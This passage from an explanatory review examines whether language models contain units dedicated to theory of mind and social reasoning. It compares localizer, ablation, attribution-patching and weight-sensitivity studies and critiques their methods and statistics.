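AlKhamissi and colleagues note that specialised units might emerge only in models larger than the ones they tested. Their results offer some support for this, since three of their ten models performed at chance, and there is no reason to expect dedicated units in a model that can't do the task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a different method and found largely separate neurons for social reasoning in models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, but not in the much weaker GPT-2.

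Jamaa and colleagues tested the original localizer on models that included some with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and still found no significant difference on average. That average could hide an effect in the largest models, so model size remains a possible explanation. If size is the explanation, the effect should grow as models get larger when researchers use the same stories and benchmarks throughout.

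### The benchmark and the scoring

A theory-of-mind benchmark is only useful for this experiment if models need theory of mind to answer it. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that ToMi meets this condition. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 answered every question correctly when the stories had the same five events as the Sally story, but did far worse on randomly generated stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the same generator, so the task itself was not confusing. A model that has learned the Sally plot could pass ToMi without tracking anyone's beliefs, so removing units that track beliefs might make little difference to its score.

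This explanation fits strong models better than the ten in the earlier study, whose combined average of 64.9% gives little sign that they had memorized the plot. ToMi alone is also unlikely to explain the result, because there was no clear effect on OpenToM and FanToM, whose stories and conversations are less formulaic.

The two studies also scored answers differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers, which yielded a choice even from a badly damaged model. Jamaa and colleagues labelled the answers with letters and prompted the model to produce the right letter. To do so, the model has to follow the instructions and match each letter to its answer, as well as solve the problem. Removing units could disrupt any of these steps.

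Sap and colleagues found that the scoring method can greatly affect a model's score. They gave a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions a set of questions about everyday social situations, each with three possible answers. It scored 53% when they compared probabilities, but no better than the 33% expected from guessing when it had to produce a letter. More recent models are much better at answering with letters, so the difference is probably smaller for the models Jamaa and colleagues used. But a damaged model might lose that skill before it loses any social reasoning. Scoring the same damaged models both ways would show how much the method affects the results.

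The scoring method can't explain the inconsistency within the earlier study, which scored all ten models by probability. It also can't easily explain why removing top or random units did similar harm in the later study, which scored both removals by letter.

### No separate units to find

The remaining possibility is that these models have no units dedicated to theory of mind, or none that this contrast can find. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) reports a mechanism that responds the same way to outdated beliefs, photographs and variables in computer code.

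The photograph contrast would miss most of that mechanism's units, but random sets would include some of them. Removing random units could then reduce accuracy on false-belief questions as much as removing the selected units, even in a model that reasons well about beliefs.

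## Removing the units found with larger story sets

The earlier removals gave mixed results, possibly because twenty stories were too few to pick out the right units. Tsvilodub and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate 1,400 new stories and repeated the experiment on 20 models. This time, removing the selected units harmed reasoning about minds more than removing a comparison set did. But removing the selected units did at least as much harm to a task that doesn't involve minds.

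### Theory of mind and implied meaning

Tsvilodub and colleagues were mainly interested in pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words. When a guest remarks that the room is cold, the host may have to work out that the guest wants the window closed. This seems to require reasoning about the guest's wishes, so models might use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatics, which the researchers call the functional integration hypothesis. The alternative, functional specialization, is that models use different mechanisms for the two. The researchers expect the truth to lie somewhere between these hypotheses.

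There is some evidence for shared machinery in people. Hauptman, Blank and Fedorenko (2023), in *Non-literal language processing is jointly supported*, pooled 74 fMRI experiments that compared non-literal language, such as metaphor, irony and indirect speech, with literal language. They placed the 825 peaks of activity on maps of three brain networks, built from localizer scans of other people, and found most in the language network or the theory-of-mind network and few in the multiple-demand network. A transformer's design doesn't require it to work the same way, but a model under pressure to compress what it learns might reuse one mechanism for both tasks.

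Across 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, scores on theory-of-mind tests correlated with scores on pragmatic tests (r = 0.68) and predicted them better than two general language tests did. But capable models tend to do well on most tests, so the researchers also examined the models' internals.

### Four sets of stories

The new stories come in 14 types, with 100 stories of each. GPT-5 wrote them after seeing examples taken or adapted from brain-imaging studies.

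| Story set | Target stories | Control stories |
|---|---|---|
| Latent beliefs | False beliefs; wishes | Outdated photographs and documents; descriptions of people; hidden physical causes; descriptions of animals and objects |
| Communicative intent | Lies; irony | Literal remarks; irrelevant remarks |
| Beliefs in economic games | Why a player made a decision | What a player ends up with |
| Moral intent | Knowingly harming someone else | Accidentally harming oneself |

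The latent-beliefs set extends the original localizer with story types from Saxe and Kanwisher's 2003 experiments, each of which deals with a different confound. In one wish story, Coach Ramirez books a soccer field and tells the team they will practise outside unless there is lightning. No storm comes, and the model must complete a sentence about where the coach wanted to practise. Nobody is mistaken and nothing is out of date, so a unit that responds to this story as well as to false beliefs is not just detecting a mismatch.

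The descriptions of people, such as one of Nora's yellow raincoat and black boots, control for the presence of a person. The stories about hidden physical causes, such as one in which a bottle of soda shatters in a freezer overnight, control for having to infer something unstated.

GPT-5 did not keep these types of control story entirely free of mental content. The original descriptions of people covered only physical appearance, but the new ones also mention habits and preferences, such as Nora's favourite outfit. The soda story begins with someone forgetting the bottle. Tsvilodub and colleagues consider the new descriptions of people acceptable because the questions don't require reasoning about minds. But a unit that responds whenever a text mentions a preference will now respond to some control stories too, which makes it harder to find.

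The researchers compared the new stories with the originals by converting both sets into vectors that summarise their content. Only the descriptions of people formed a group clearly separate from the originals. This suggests that the new belief stories resemble the old ones, but belief stories and their controls could still differ in wording as much as before. Nobody has scanned people's brains while they read the new stories, so it is also unknown whether the stories would identify the theory-of-mind network in people.

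The games set has the closest controls. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other player rejects the split, neither gets anything. For example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch records the offer as 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target prompt is about what Ben evidently believes, and the control prompt is about how much money he will now have. Both prompts use the same story, so people, events and topic cannot explain a difference in their results.

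However, the two prompts end differently. The researchers measured the units at the last token, so a unit could distinguish the prompts by whether a belief or a sum of money comes next, or by the word "believes".

### The minimum-statistic method

The latent-beliefs set has two types of target story and four types of control. The simplest way to choose units is to pool the 200 target stories, pool the 400 control stories, and calculate one t for each unit. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this the simple method. They also tried a stricter, "conjunctive" method, which compares each target type with each control type separately and keeps the lowest of the eight results:

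$$m = \min_{j,k}\; t(T_j, C_k)$$

Here $T_j$ is one type of target story, $C_k$ is one type of control story, and $t(T_j, C_k)$ is the unit's t for that pair.

The table shows three invented units. Each has the same average activity for false beliefs and for wishes, and a standard deviation of 1 within every story type.

| | Unit for thoughts | Unit for people | Unit for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
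| False beliefs and wishes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Photographs | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Descriptions of people | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Physical causes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Animals and objects | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **t with pooled stories** | **8.1** | **6.1** | **−2.0** |
| **Lowest t of the eight pairs** | **4.9** | **0.4** | **−4.9** |

The unit for people responds almost as strongly to Nora's raincoat as to false beliefs, but it responds much less to the other three control types, so its pooled t is 6.1. Its lowest t is 0.4, so the conjunctive method rejects it. The unit for thoughts passes because it responds more to every target type than to any control type.

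The method comes from brain imaging. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, criticised a common test of whether a brain area responds in several comparisons at once. Researchers took the lowest statistic across the comparisons and tested it against the hypothesis that none of the effects was real. A significant result therefore showed only that at least one effect was real, but many researchers took it to mean that all of them were. Nichols and colleagues showed that every comparison has to be significant on its own, which is equivalent to requiring the lowest statistic to pass the threshold for a single test.

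The version for language models has a flaw, at least as the published formula describes it. Tsvilodub and colleagues rank units by the absolute value of their lowest t. The unit for objects in the table has a lowest t of −4.9, so it would tie with the unit for thoughts, even though it responds only to stories about things like penguins. The simple method would probably have excluded it. A proper test for units that respond less to target stories would require all eight t-values to be strongly negative, but this ranking requires only one.

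The two methods selected partly different units. The proportion chosen by both was 0.50 for the latent-beliefs stories and 0.66 for the communicative-intent stories. The harm from removing the units did not differ credibly between the methods, which suggests that only some of the units each method selected may matter.

### Do the units respond to new stories?

In ten rounds of tests on held-out stories, the units found with the moral-intent stories, the games stories or all four sets pooled generalised best, distinguishing target from control stories in at least nine rounds. Units found with the communicative-intent stories did about as well as those found with the latent-beliefs stories, succeeding in at least eight rounds with the simple method but only five to seven with the conjunctive one. Because of a coding error, the researchers could not report results for a third conjunctive selection,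 which combined the communicative-intent and latent-beliefs sets.

A stricter method should leave fewer false positives, so its lower success rate is surprising. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the conjunctive selections may be noisier. Each of the eight comparisons uses only 100 stories on each side, and a minimum depends on whichever comparison comes out lowest.

### Removing the units from 20 models

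The removal experiment used versions of Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Gemma with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested each model on 19 to 24 sets of theory-of-mind and pragmatic questions, chosen because the intact model scored above chance on them. This avoids a weakness of the earlier experiment, in which three of the ten models could hardly do the task even when intact.

The theory-of-mind questions also cover more than the Sally story. Some ask what people feel or what they will probably do next, and one set asks about the motives of moving triangles. In another set, BigToM, a model gets credit only when it answers both the false-belief and the true-belief version of a story correctly. A damaged model that always named an object's latest location would score zero on such pairs, so on this test a change in answering habits can't be mistaken for a loss limited to false beliefs.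 The pragmatic questions cover sarcasm, metaphor, indirect answers and similar uses of language.

For each selection, the researchers removed the chosen units and, as a control, an equal number of the least selective ones. They estimated the losses with a regression that combined all the models and all eight ways of choosing units. They call an effect credible when its 95% credible interval excludes zero. Under the regression, the true value has a 95% probability of lying within this interval.

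Removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores by an estimated 0.25 (interval 0.14 to 0.35) and pragmatic scores by 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39). These losses exceeded those from removing the least selective units by 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) for theory of mind and 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) for pragmatics. If these figures are in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of regression, a loss of 0.25 would lower a model's accuracy from 60% to about 54%, and the additional 0.06 would be about 1.5 percentage points.

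About three quarters of the harm to theory of mind therefore also occurs when the researchers remove units that barely distinguish the stories. In the earlier experiment, removing random units accounted for a similar share of the drop in false-belief scores. The difference is more reliable this time but still small.

The harm from removing the units did not differ credibly between smaller and larger models, although the intervals were wide enough to allow a moderate difference. Tsvilodub and colleagues contrast their positive result with the weak evidence from the much smaller original story set. They also changed the token at which they measured units, the comparison units and the test questions, so the number of stories may not be the only reason the results differ. Running the new procedure with ten stories of each type would show how much the extra stories helped.

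### Is the damage specific to social reasoning?

If a model needs the selected units for everything it does, removing them will harm both theory of mind and pragmatics, even if the two share no specialized mechanism. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore also tested the models with these units removed on grammar (BLiMP) and on whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* reports that the theory-of-mind network in people responded only weakly to an informative text with no mental content.

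The models lost an estimated 0.13 on the language tests, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35. This loss is not credible because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes losses larger than the 0.30 estimated for pragmatics. In a direct comparison, the loss on pragmatics was larger by an estimated 0.17, but this difference was not credible either (interval from −0.07 to 0.41). The experiment therefore does not establish whether the units matter more for pragmatics than for language in general. With only two language tests, it could detect only a fairly large difference.

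### Results for each story set

The overall averages combine selections that gave very different results. In the table, "extra" is the loss from removing the selected units minus the loss from removing the least selective ones. Bold figures are credibly different from zero.

| Stories and method | Theory of mind: loss | Extra | Pragmatics: loss | Extra | Language: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
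| Games | **0.59** | **0.49** | **0.58** | **0.50** | **0.36** |
| Latent beliefs, simple | **0.34** | **0.27** | **0.39** | **0.22** | 0.20 |
| Latent beliefs, conjunctive | **0.26** | 0.14 | **0.36** | **0.15** | 0.18 |
| All four sets, simple | **0.22** | −0.05 | **0.29** | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Moral intent | **0.19** | −0.11 | **0.16** | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Communicative intent, simple | **0.14** | −0.05 | **0.23** | −0.05 | 0.03 |
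| Latent beliefs and communicative intent, conjunctive | **0.14** | −0.04 | **0.21** | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Communicative intent, conjunctive | 0.08 | −0.12 | **0.16** | **−0.13** | 0.03 |

Only the units found with the games and latent-beliefs stories mattered more than the least selective units. Removing the games units had by far the largest effect. Averaged over the other seven rows, the extra loss is less than 0.01 for both theory of mind and pragmatics. But the games units were also the only ones whose removal credibly harmed general language ability, so they are poor evidence for machinery dedicated to social reasoning.

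The latent-beliefs stories provide better evidence. Removing the units found with the simple method harmed theory-of-mind performance clearly more than removing the least selective units did, without a credible loss on the language tests. However, the estimated language loss was 0.20, more than half the loss on theory of mind, and its interval reached 0.50.

The moral-intent units responded very consistently to new stories, yet removing them did no more harm than removing units that hardly responded at all.

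The communicative-intent stories are about lies and irony, so they should have been the most relevant to pragmatics. But removing the units identified with these stories and the conjunctive method harmed pragmatics credibly less than removing the least selective units did. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this result puzzling. It fits poorly with their hypothesis, because if theory of mind and pragmatics share mechanisms, researchers should also be able to locate them with stories about implied meaning.

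The format of these stories may be partly responsible. All four types end with the same question, whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The right answer is always "deceitful" or "ironic" for target stories and "literal" or "meaningless" for controls. A unit that only helps the model produce the word "ironic" would therefore respond differently to target and control stories. Consistent with this explanation, the selected units were concentrated in the last blocks, where a model is close to choosing its next word. Removing such units would do little harm on tests with different answers.

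The brain evidence for this set is also less direct. GPT-5 imitated the materials from *Neural correlates underlying the comprehension of deceitful and ironic communicative intentions* (Bosco, Parola and Morese, 2017). That study found that lies and irony both activated a network in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The network included the left inferior frontal gyrus, whose response to the belief stories did not hold up when Dodell-Feder and colleagues tested it across individual stories.

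### Keeping track of what is in a box

Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 13 of the models a test of entity tracking, the ability to follow things and their states through a text. The model reads a description of several numbered boxes and their contents, then completes a sentence such as "Box 3 contains". The test has no characters who could hold a false belief.

Removing the units found with the latent-beliefs or games stories harmed entity tracking (such as knowing what is in a box) about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. For most of the story sets, removing the units harmed entity tracking the most. This is a serious problem for calling them theory-of-mind units, because they seem to matter at least as much for entity tracking as for theory of mind.

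The removals damaged some kinds of reasoning more than others. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested analogies, such as choosing "pigeon" rather than "dog" to complete "jacket is to clothing as ... is to bird". Removing the games units harmed performance on analogies less than on theory-of-mind tasks, but removing some other selections of units produced a different pattern. They conclude that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on entity tracking, in addition to mechanisms for social reasoning.

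The data would also fit a simpler account in which the units track entities and do nothing specifically social. To answer a question about Sally, a model has to track where the marble was and where it went, so removing entity-tracking units would also lower its theory-of-mind scores. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* describes one mechanism that could support both entity tracking and theory of mind.

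The stories may favour units that track objects. In one false-belief story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer. None of the four control types is built around an object that moves, so a unit that tracks the keys could look selective for beliefs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the wish stories don't depend on moving objects either. The conjunctive method should have excluded units that responded only to moves, yet removing the units it selected also harmed entity tracking the most.

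Ranking units by absolute t could also contribute, because it also selects units that are more active during the control stories. In the games set, the control question is how much money a player has at the end, so some of the selected "belief" units may track money. Tsvilodub and colleagues could check this by removing units with positive t and units with negative t separately.

They could also remove fewer units. If tracking and social reasoning depend on different units within the selected 1%, a smaller removal might harm one and spare the other. A more direct test would use stories that require a model to track the same objects but differ in whether they include a character's belief. If removing the units harmed only the answers about the belief, the case for a social function would be much stronger.

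## Whether social reasoning is separated from other abilities inside models

Removing the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues found with belief stories also made models worse at keeping track of what is in a box. Perhaps models have no separate machinery for social reasoning, or the localizer picks out the wrong parts. Without using a localizer, Han and colleagues found the neurons that most affected a model's answers on each of 46 tasks, then checked which tasks had neurons in common.

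### Attribution patching

A localizer selects units by how they respond to stories. Han and colleagues instead selected neurons in the feed-forward layers by their effect on the answer, which they estimated using attribution patching.

Each task is a set of paired prompts that differ slightly but need different answers. "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?" should lead to "joyful", and the same prompt with "lost" should lead to "sad". Patching a neuron means running the model on one prompt while giving that neuron the value it had on the other. If this moves the answer from "sad" towards "joyful", the neuron matters for the task.

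The models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million of these neurons, so patching them one at a time would take very long. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ on each of the two prompts, and $L$ is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative one. The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which $L$ changes with the neuron's activity.

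Suppose a neuron has a value of 0.9 for "won" and 0.2 for "lost", with a gradient of 0.5. Its attribution patching score is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A second neuron's value falls from 3.0 for "won" to 0 for "lost", but its gradient is only 0.01, so its score is 0.03. A localizer that compared stories about winning and losing could easily rank the second neuron higher, because its response differs more. Attribution patching ranks the first far higher, because the second has almost no influence on the answer.

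The estimate assumes a linear effect, in which changing a neuron's activity ten times as much moves the answer ten times as far. Real effects can level off or reverse, so Han and colleagues also changed the selected neurons' activity directly and measured the loss of accuracy.

### Overlap between tasks

The 46 tasks cover language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Han and colleagues ran them on six open models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They included a task for a model only if the model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. They then used only the pairs the model had answered correctly, to avoid looking for the mechanism behind an ability the model lacks.

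For each task, the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores were selected. The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons selected for both divided by the number selected for at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. If each task has 2,000 selected neurons, these averages correspond to about 457 shared neurons for two tasks in the same domain and 117 for two tasks in different domains.

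Two random sets of that size would share only about two neurons, so the domains are far from completely separate. They are still separate enough that a clustering program, using overlap alone, sorted the tasks into four groups that closely matched the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The neurons for the reasoning domains were mostly in the same middle and later layers, but the domains shared few neurons within each layer.

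### What happens when researchers change the neurons

To test whether the shared neurons matter, Han and colleagues changed the values of neurons selected for one task while the model did another. For example, they could find the neurons for inferring a person's goals, then ask the model how Ali feels after winning while giving those neurons the values they have when Ali loses. They call this ablation, but it feeds the model misleading information through the neurons rather than just silencing them.

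Changing neurons from a task in the same domain lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for neurons from another domain. The results differed greatly between domains. The last three columns of the table show the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Own neurons, own tasks | Own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, own tasks |
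|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and therefore supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations, compared with 72 for social reasoning. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points.

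The evidence for separation is weakest for social reasoning. Changing its neurons lowered performance by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points elsewhere. Neither this difference nor the one between 7.9 and 3.7 was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146), although both differences were significant in the other three domains. The social tasks do share significantly more neurons with each other than with other tasks (p = 0.017), but it is less clear how much those shared neurons matter.

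Han and colleagues also tried ordinary ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Setting the social neurons to zero lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 1.5 points and on tasks from other domains by 0.6. Setting other domains' neurons to zero lowered accuracy on social tasks by 0.8. The differences between these drops were statistically significant but below one point. The larger losses in the main experiment therefore depend partly on the misleading values.

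The measured separation also depends on how many neurons are selected. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 2.1 times for the top 1%, the share that localizer studies usually remove. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because larger sets overlap more by chance. Still, if the most specialised neurons are a small fraction of the top 1%, removing all of it will also remove many neurons that serve other abilities. Li and Subramani's results suggest that the size of the parts matters as well.

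### Could word meanings explain the result?

Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. Neurons that only encode these topics could make the domains look separate even if the model reasoned about them all in the same way.

As one control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 does well on the language tasks but gets both prompts of a pair right in only 3% of formal pairs, 5% of physical pairs and 9% of social pairs. It usually prefers the same answer to both prompts, so it scores below the 25% expected from guessing. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three reasoning domains from each other. Since GPT-2 also represents the meanings of words about people and objects, Han and colleagues conclude that word meanings alone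 don't produce the separation.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Attribution patching depends on differences between the two prompts that affect the answer, and GPT-2 hardly distinguishes the prompts. The method can therefore detect little, regardless of what the model encodes about words. Larger models also represent meaning in much more detail, so a grouping by topic might appear in them but not in GPT-2.

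The other control measured the similarity of the prompts directly. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the words they use, by two standard measures of word and sentence meaning, and by the vectors that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to words before its first block. None of these groupings matched the four domains as well as the grouping by neurons did. The best of them used SBERT, which turns whole sentences into vectors, and had an agreement of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the neurons.

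Han and colleagues then tested whether tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons when their prompts were equally similar. They did with all four measures of similarity, but the effect was smallest with SBERT, at 0.14 compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the others. SBERT captures more of a sentence's meaning than the other measures and explains more of the overlap, so a better measure might explain still more.

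These controls used only the prompts, not the answers. Because attribution patching measures a neuron's effect on the choice between two answers, neurons that help produce words for emotions could score highly on several social tasks without helping to infer anyone's feelings. Effects like this can't explain all the overlap within domains, because sums written in digits and sums written in words drew on many of the same neurons despite needing different-looking answers. A fair test of the social tasks would also vary the form of the answer.

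The task format is another difficulty. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which gives two worked examples before the question, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. Neurons that help the model follow worked examples could add to the overlap among the physical tasks and between the physical and social ones.

### What the social tasks measure

Only one of the nine social tasks is about beliefs. Three are about emotions, two about whether an action is moral or appropriate, two about relationships (such as who is whose boss) and one about goals. In the task about goals, Ali goes to the gym every day, and the correct answer is that Ali wants to exercise.

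In the belief task, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside. The model has to say whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Ali is right in both versions, so a model could answer correctly from the candle's location without representing what Ali thinks, as in any true-belief story. None of the nine tasks has a character with a false belief.

The mixture of tasks may explain why the social neurons had such small effects. If judging manners and inferring beliefs depend on different neurons, changing the neurons for one will have little effect on the other. In people, too, the brain regions that respond to stories about minds do not all have the same function. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their nine tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner, so their assignment of all nine to the theory-of-mind network is a hypothesis.

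They also had no photograph condition, so the experiment could not have detected whether their social neurons were equally important for questions about an outdated photograph or a misleading sign. It did not cover attention heads either, some of which handle beliefs and photographs alike. A simple extension would be to add a false-belief task and a matching photograph task to the collection. The case for a social domain would be much stronger if the neurons for false beliefs overlapped more with those for emotions and goals than with those for photographs.

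### A few sensitive weights

The studies discussed so far changed a model's activity while it was reading. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead changed the model's weights, which stay the same from one text to the next. The study appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, according to Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work.

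Wu and colleagues looked for weights to which the answers on theory-of-mind stories are most sensitive. For a weight $\theta_j$, they estimated sensitivity as

$$F_{jj} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's error on story $i$ and $n$ is the number of stories. A weight scores highly if small changes to it would change the error a lot, in either direction. The researchers selected the highest-scoring weights and removed from the selection any that were among the most sensitive for ordinary web text. They then replaced each remaining weight with the average of the unselected weights around it.

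For each model, the researchers tried changing 25 different shares of the weights, from 0.0002% to 0.005%, and reported the share that lowered theory-of-mind scores most. For Llama-3-8B this was 0.003%, or at most about 240,000 of its 8 billion weights. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

The test, by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, includes stories in which someone misjudges what a container holds or where an object is. Each false-belief story has three true-belief versions, such as one in which James sees Linda move his keys. If the changes damaged only the ability to reason about false beliefs, scores on the true-belief versions should have stayed about the same.

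Across the 14 models that use the most common method of encoding word positions, changing the models lowered the average score from 57% to 46%. False-belief scores fell by about 9 points, less than true-belief scores, which fell by about 13. The pattern varied from model to model. In Llama-3-8B, false-belief scores fell by 31 points and true-belief scores by only 7. In the version of the same model trained to follow instructions, false-belief scores rose by 2 points and true-belief scores fell by 13. The test was also hard for the unchanged models, which averaged only 30% on stories in which the character watches the object move.

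Wu and colleagues found that altering the models damaged abilities well outside theory of mind. The altered models were worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most did worse on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The losses were larger in subjects such as moral scenarios and logical fallacies than in high-school mathematics.

The researchers describe the effect on general language ability as marginal, because the models remained almost as good at predicting ordinary text. That is true of some models, but Qwen2.5-7B, which had the largest loss on theory of mind, also became about 19% worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity.

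The paper's explanation of the damage also involves general mechanisms rather than specifically social ones. Most of these models use rotary position encoding, which records where each word is by rotating the vectors that attention heads compare. The sensitive weights were concentrated in the parts of those vectors that carry the strongest signals. Attention heads also tend to direct spare attention to the first token of a text. After the weights changed, more than 30% of the positions receiving this spare attention in one layer of Llama-3-8B moved, so that heads attended to commas, for instance, instead of the words they had attended to before.

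In the university's announcement, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says that models use patterns for tracking words' positions "to form internal 'beliefs' and make social inferences". The experiment supports a weaker claim, because a model has to know which words go with which to follow any story. Disturbing that ability would lower scores on theory-of-mind stories even if the model had separate machinery for beliefs, or no such machinery at all.

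The fifteenth model, Jamba-1.5-Mini, does not use rotary encoding, and no choice of weights lowered its theory-of-mind score. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoding matters. However, Jamba also replaces most of its attention layers with a different design, so either difference could explain the exception.

### Topo-Omni, a model with its units on a map

Ordinary models have no clusters of neighbouring units to look for, so other researchers have trained models to have a clearer internal organization. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) gave every unit a position on a flat sheet. They began with a Qwen model that accepts text, sound and video, and trained it further on 4,364 videos. The training rewarded the model for describing the videos as the original model did and for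 making nearby units respond alike. Nothing in the training referred to beliefs or social reasoning.

The resulting model, Topo-Omni, developed clusters for faces, scenes and voices. The researchers then gave it the texts of the language, multiple-demand and theory-of-mind localizers. They used d-prime to measure how well each selected group of units separated the two sides of its contrast. D-prime here is the difference between the average responses to the two sides, relative to how much the responses vary.

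| Localizer | Contrast | d-prime | Chance that a response to the first condition is the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences and non-words | 1.39 | 84% |
| Multiple-demand | Arithmetic and stories | 0.54 | 65% |
| Theory of mind | False beliefs and false photographs | 0.15 | 54% |

The last column converts d-prime into the probability that a randomly chosen response to a belief story is higher than a randomly chosen response to a photograph story, assuming both sets of responses follow bell curves with the same spread. That probability is 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

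The three values are not directly comparable because some contrasts are subtler than others. Sums look nothing like stories, whereas the photograph stories are meant to differ from the belief stories only in mental content, so we should expect a lower value for theory of mind. Even so, 0.15 is low, and theory of mind also gave a weak result in a separate analysis that corrected for the number of units tested. No unit passed the threshold of 0.001 that the researchers used for the other localizers, so they relaxed it to 0.05 for theory of mind alone.

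The paper also reports a very small p-value for the difference in the theory-of-mind group. This gives little reason for more confidence, because the calculation treats 598 units as independent observations even though the training had made neighbouring units respond alike.

The paper's evidence that its clusters affect the model's behaviour comes from vision. Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units nearly eliminated the model's ability to identify faces but left its recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Stimulating 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face in almost every picture. The researchers report no such experiment for the theory-of-mind network. Its units respond weakly to belief stories, and nobody has shown that the model needs them to answer a question about a belief.

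### A model with a social expert

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) decided in advance which part of a model should handle social reasoning. They made four copies of each block of an existing language model to serve as "experts" for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. At every block, a small component called a router sends each token to one of the four experts.

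To give the experts their roles, the researchers collected 3,055 problems with step-by-step solutions. GPT-4o labelled every sentence of the solutions with one of the four domains, and each expert trained on the sentences with its label. The router then learned to choose between experts, and finally the whole model trained on 939,000 general examples without labels. The experts largely kept their roles after this stage, and the router sent social questions mainly to the social expert. Its tendency to choose that expert for a sentence also correlated with people's ratings of how much the sentence was about someone's mental state (r = 0.7).

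Removing the logic expert caused large losses on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved the scores, so the social expert is not needed for mathematics. It is less certain whether the social expert is needed for theory of mind, because the main tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and mixed reasoning, and none was designed around false beliefs.

The researchers then ran the same three localizers, using the original ten belief and ten photograph stories for theory of mind. Because they had built the experts, they knew which one each localizer should identify. The multiple-demand localizer mainly selected units in the logic expert. The language localizer selected units in the language expert in early blocks, but in the world-knowledge expert in later ones. The theory-of-mind localizer was the least successful at finding its expert, although it did better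 in the 3-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one.

These results are for the most selective 10% of units. The project page for *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* reports that when only the top 1% are selected, the theory-of-mind localizer "does not identify units in the Social expert."

The researchers suggest that ten pairs of stories were too few, since the other two localizers used far more material. The small number of stories can't be the only reason, because the same stories worked better in the larger model. The researchers also suggest that a model has to acquire theory of mind before a localizer can find it, and a model with 1 billion parameters may not have done so.

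A third possibility is that the social expert handles much more than reasoning about beliefs, because it was trained on the broader category of sentences that GPT-4o classified as social. If the router sends both belief stories and photograph stories about people to that expert, the contrast between them will largely cancel out its activity.

### What imposed organization can show about ordinary models

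A model with a known division is useful for testing the localizer. In an ordinary model, a failure to find theory-of-mind units could mean that there are none or that the test missed them. The social expert is where such units ought to be, but the top-1% test missed it. Failed localizer experiments are therefore weaker evidence that ordinary models have no parts for social reasoning, though this result doesn't show that they have any.

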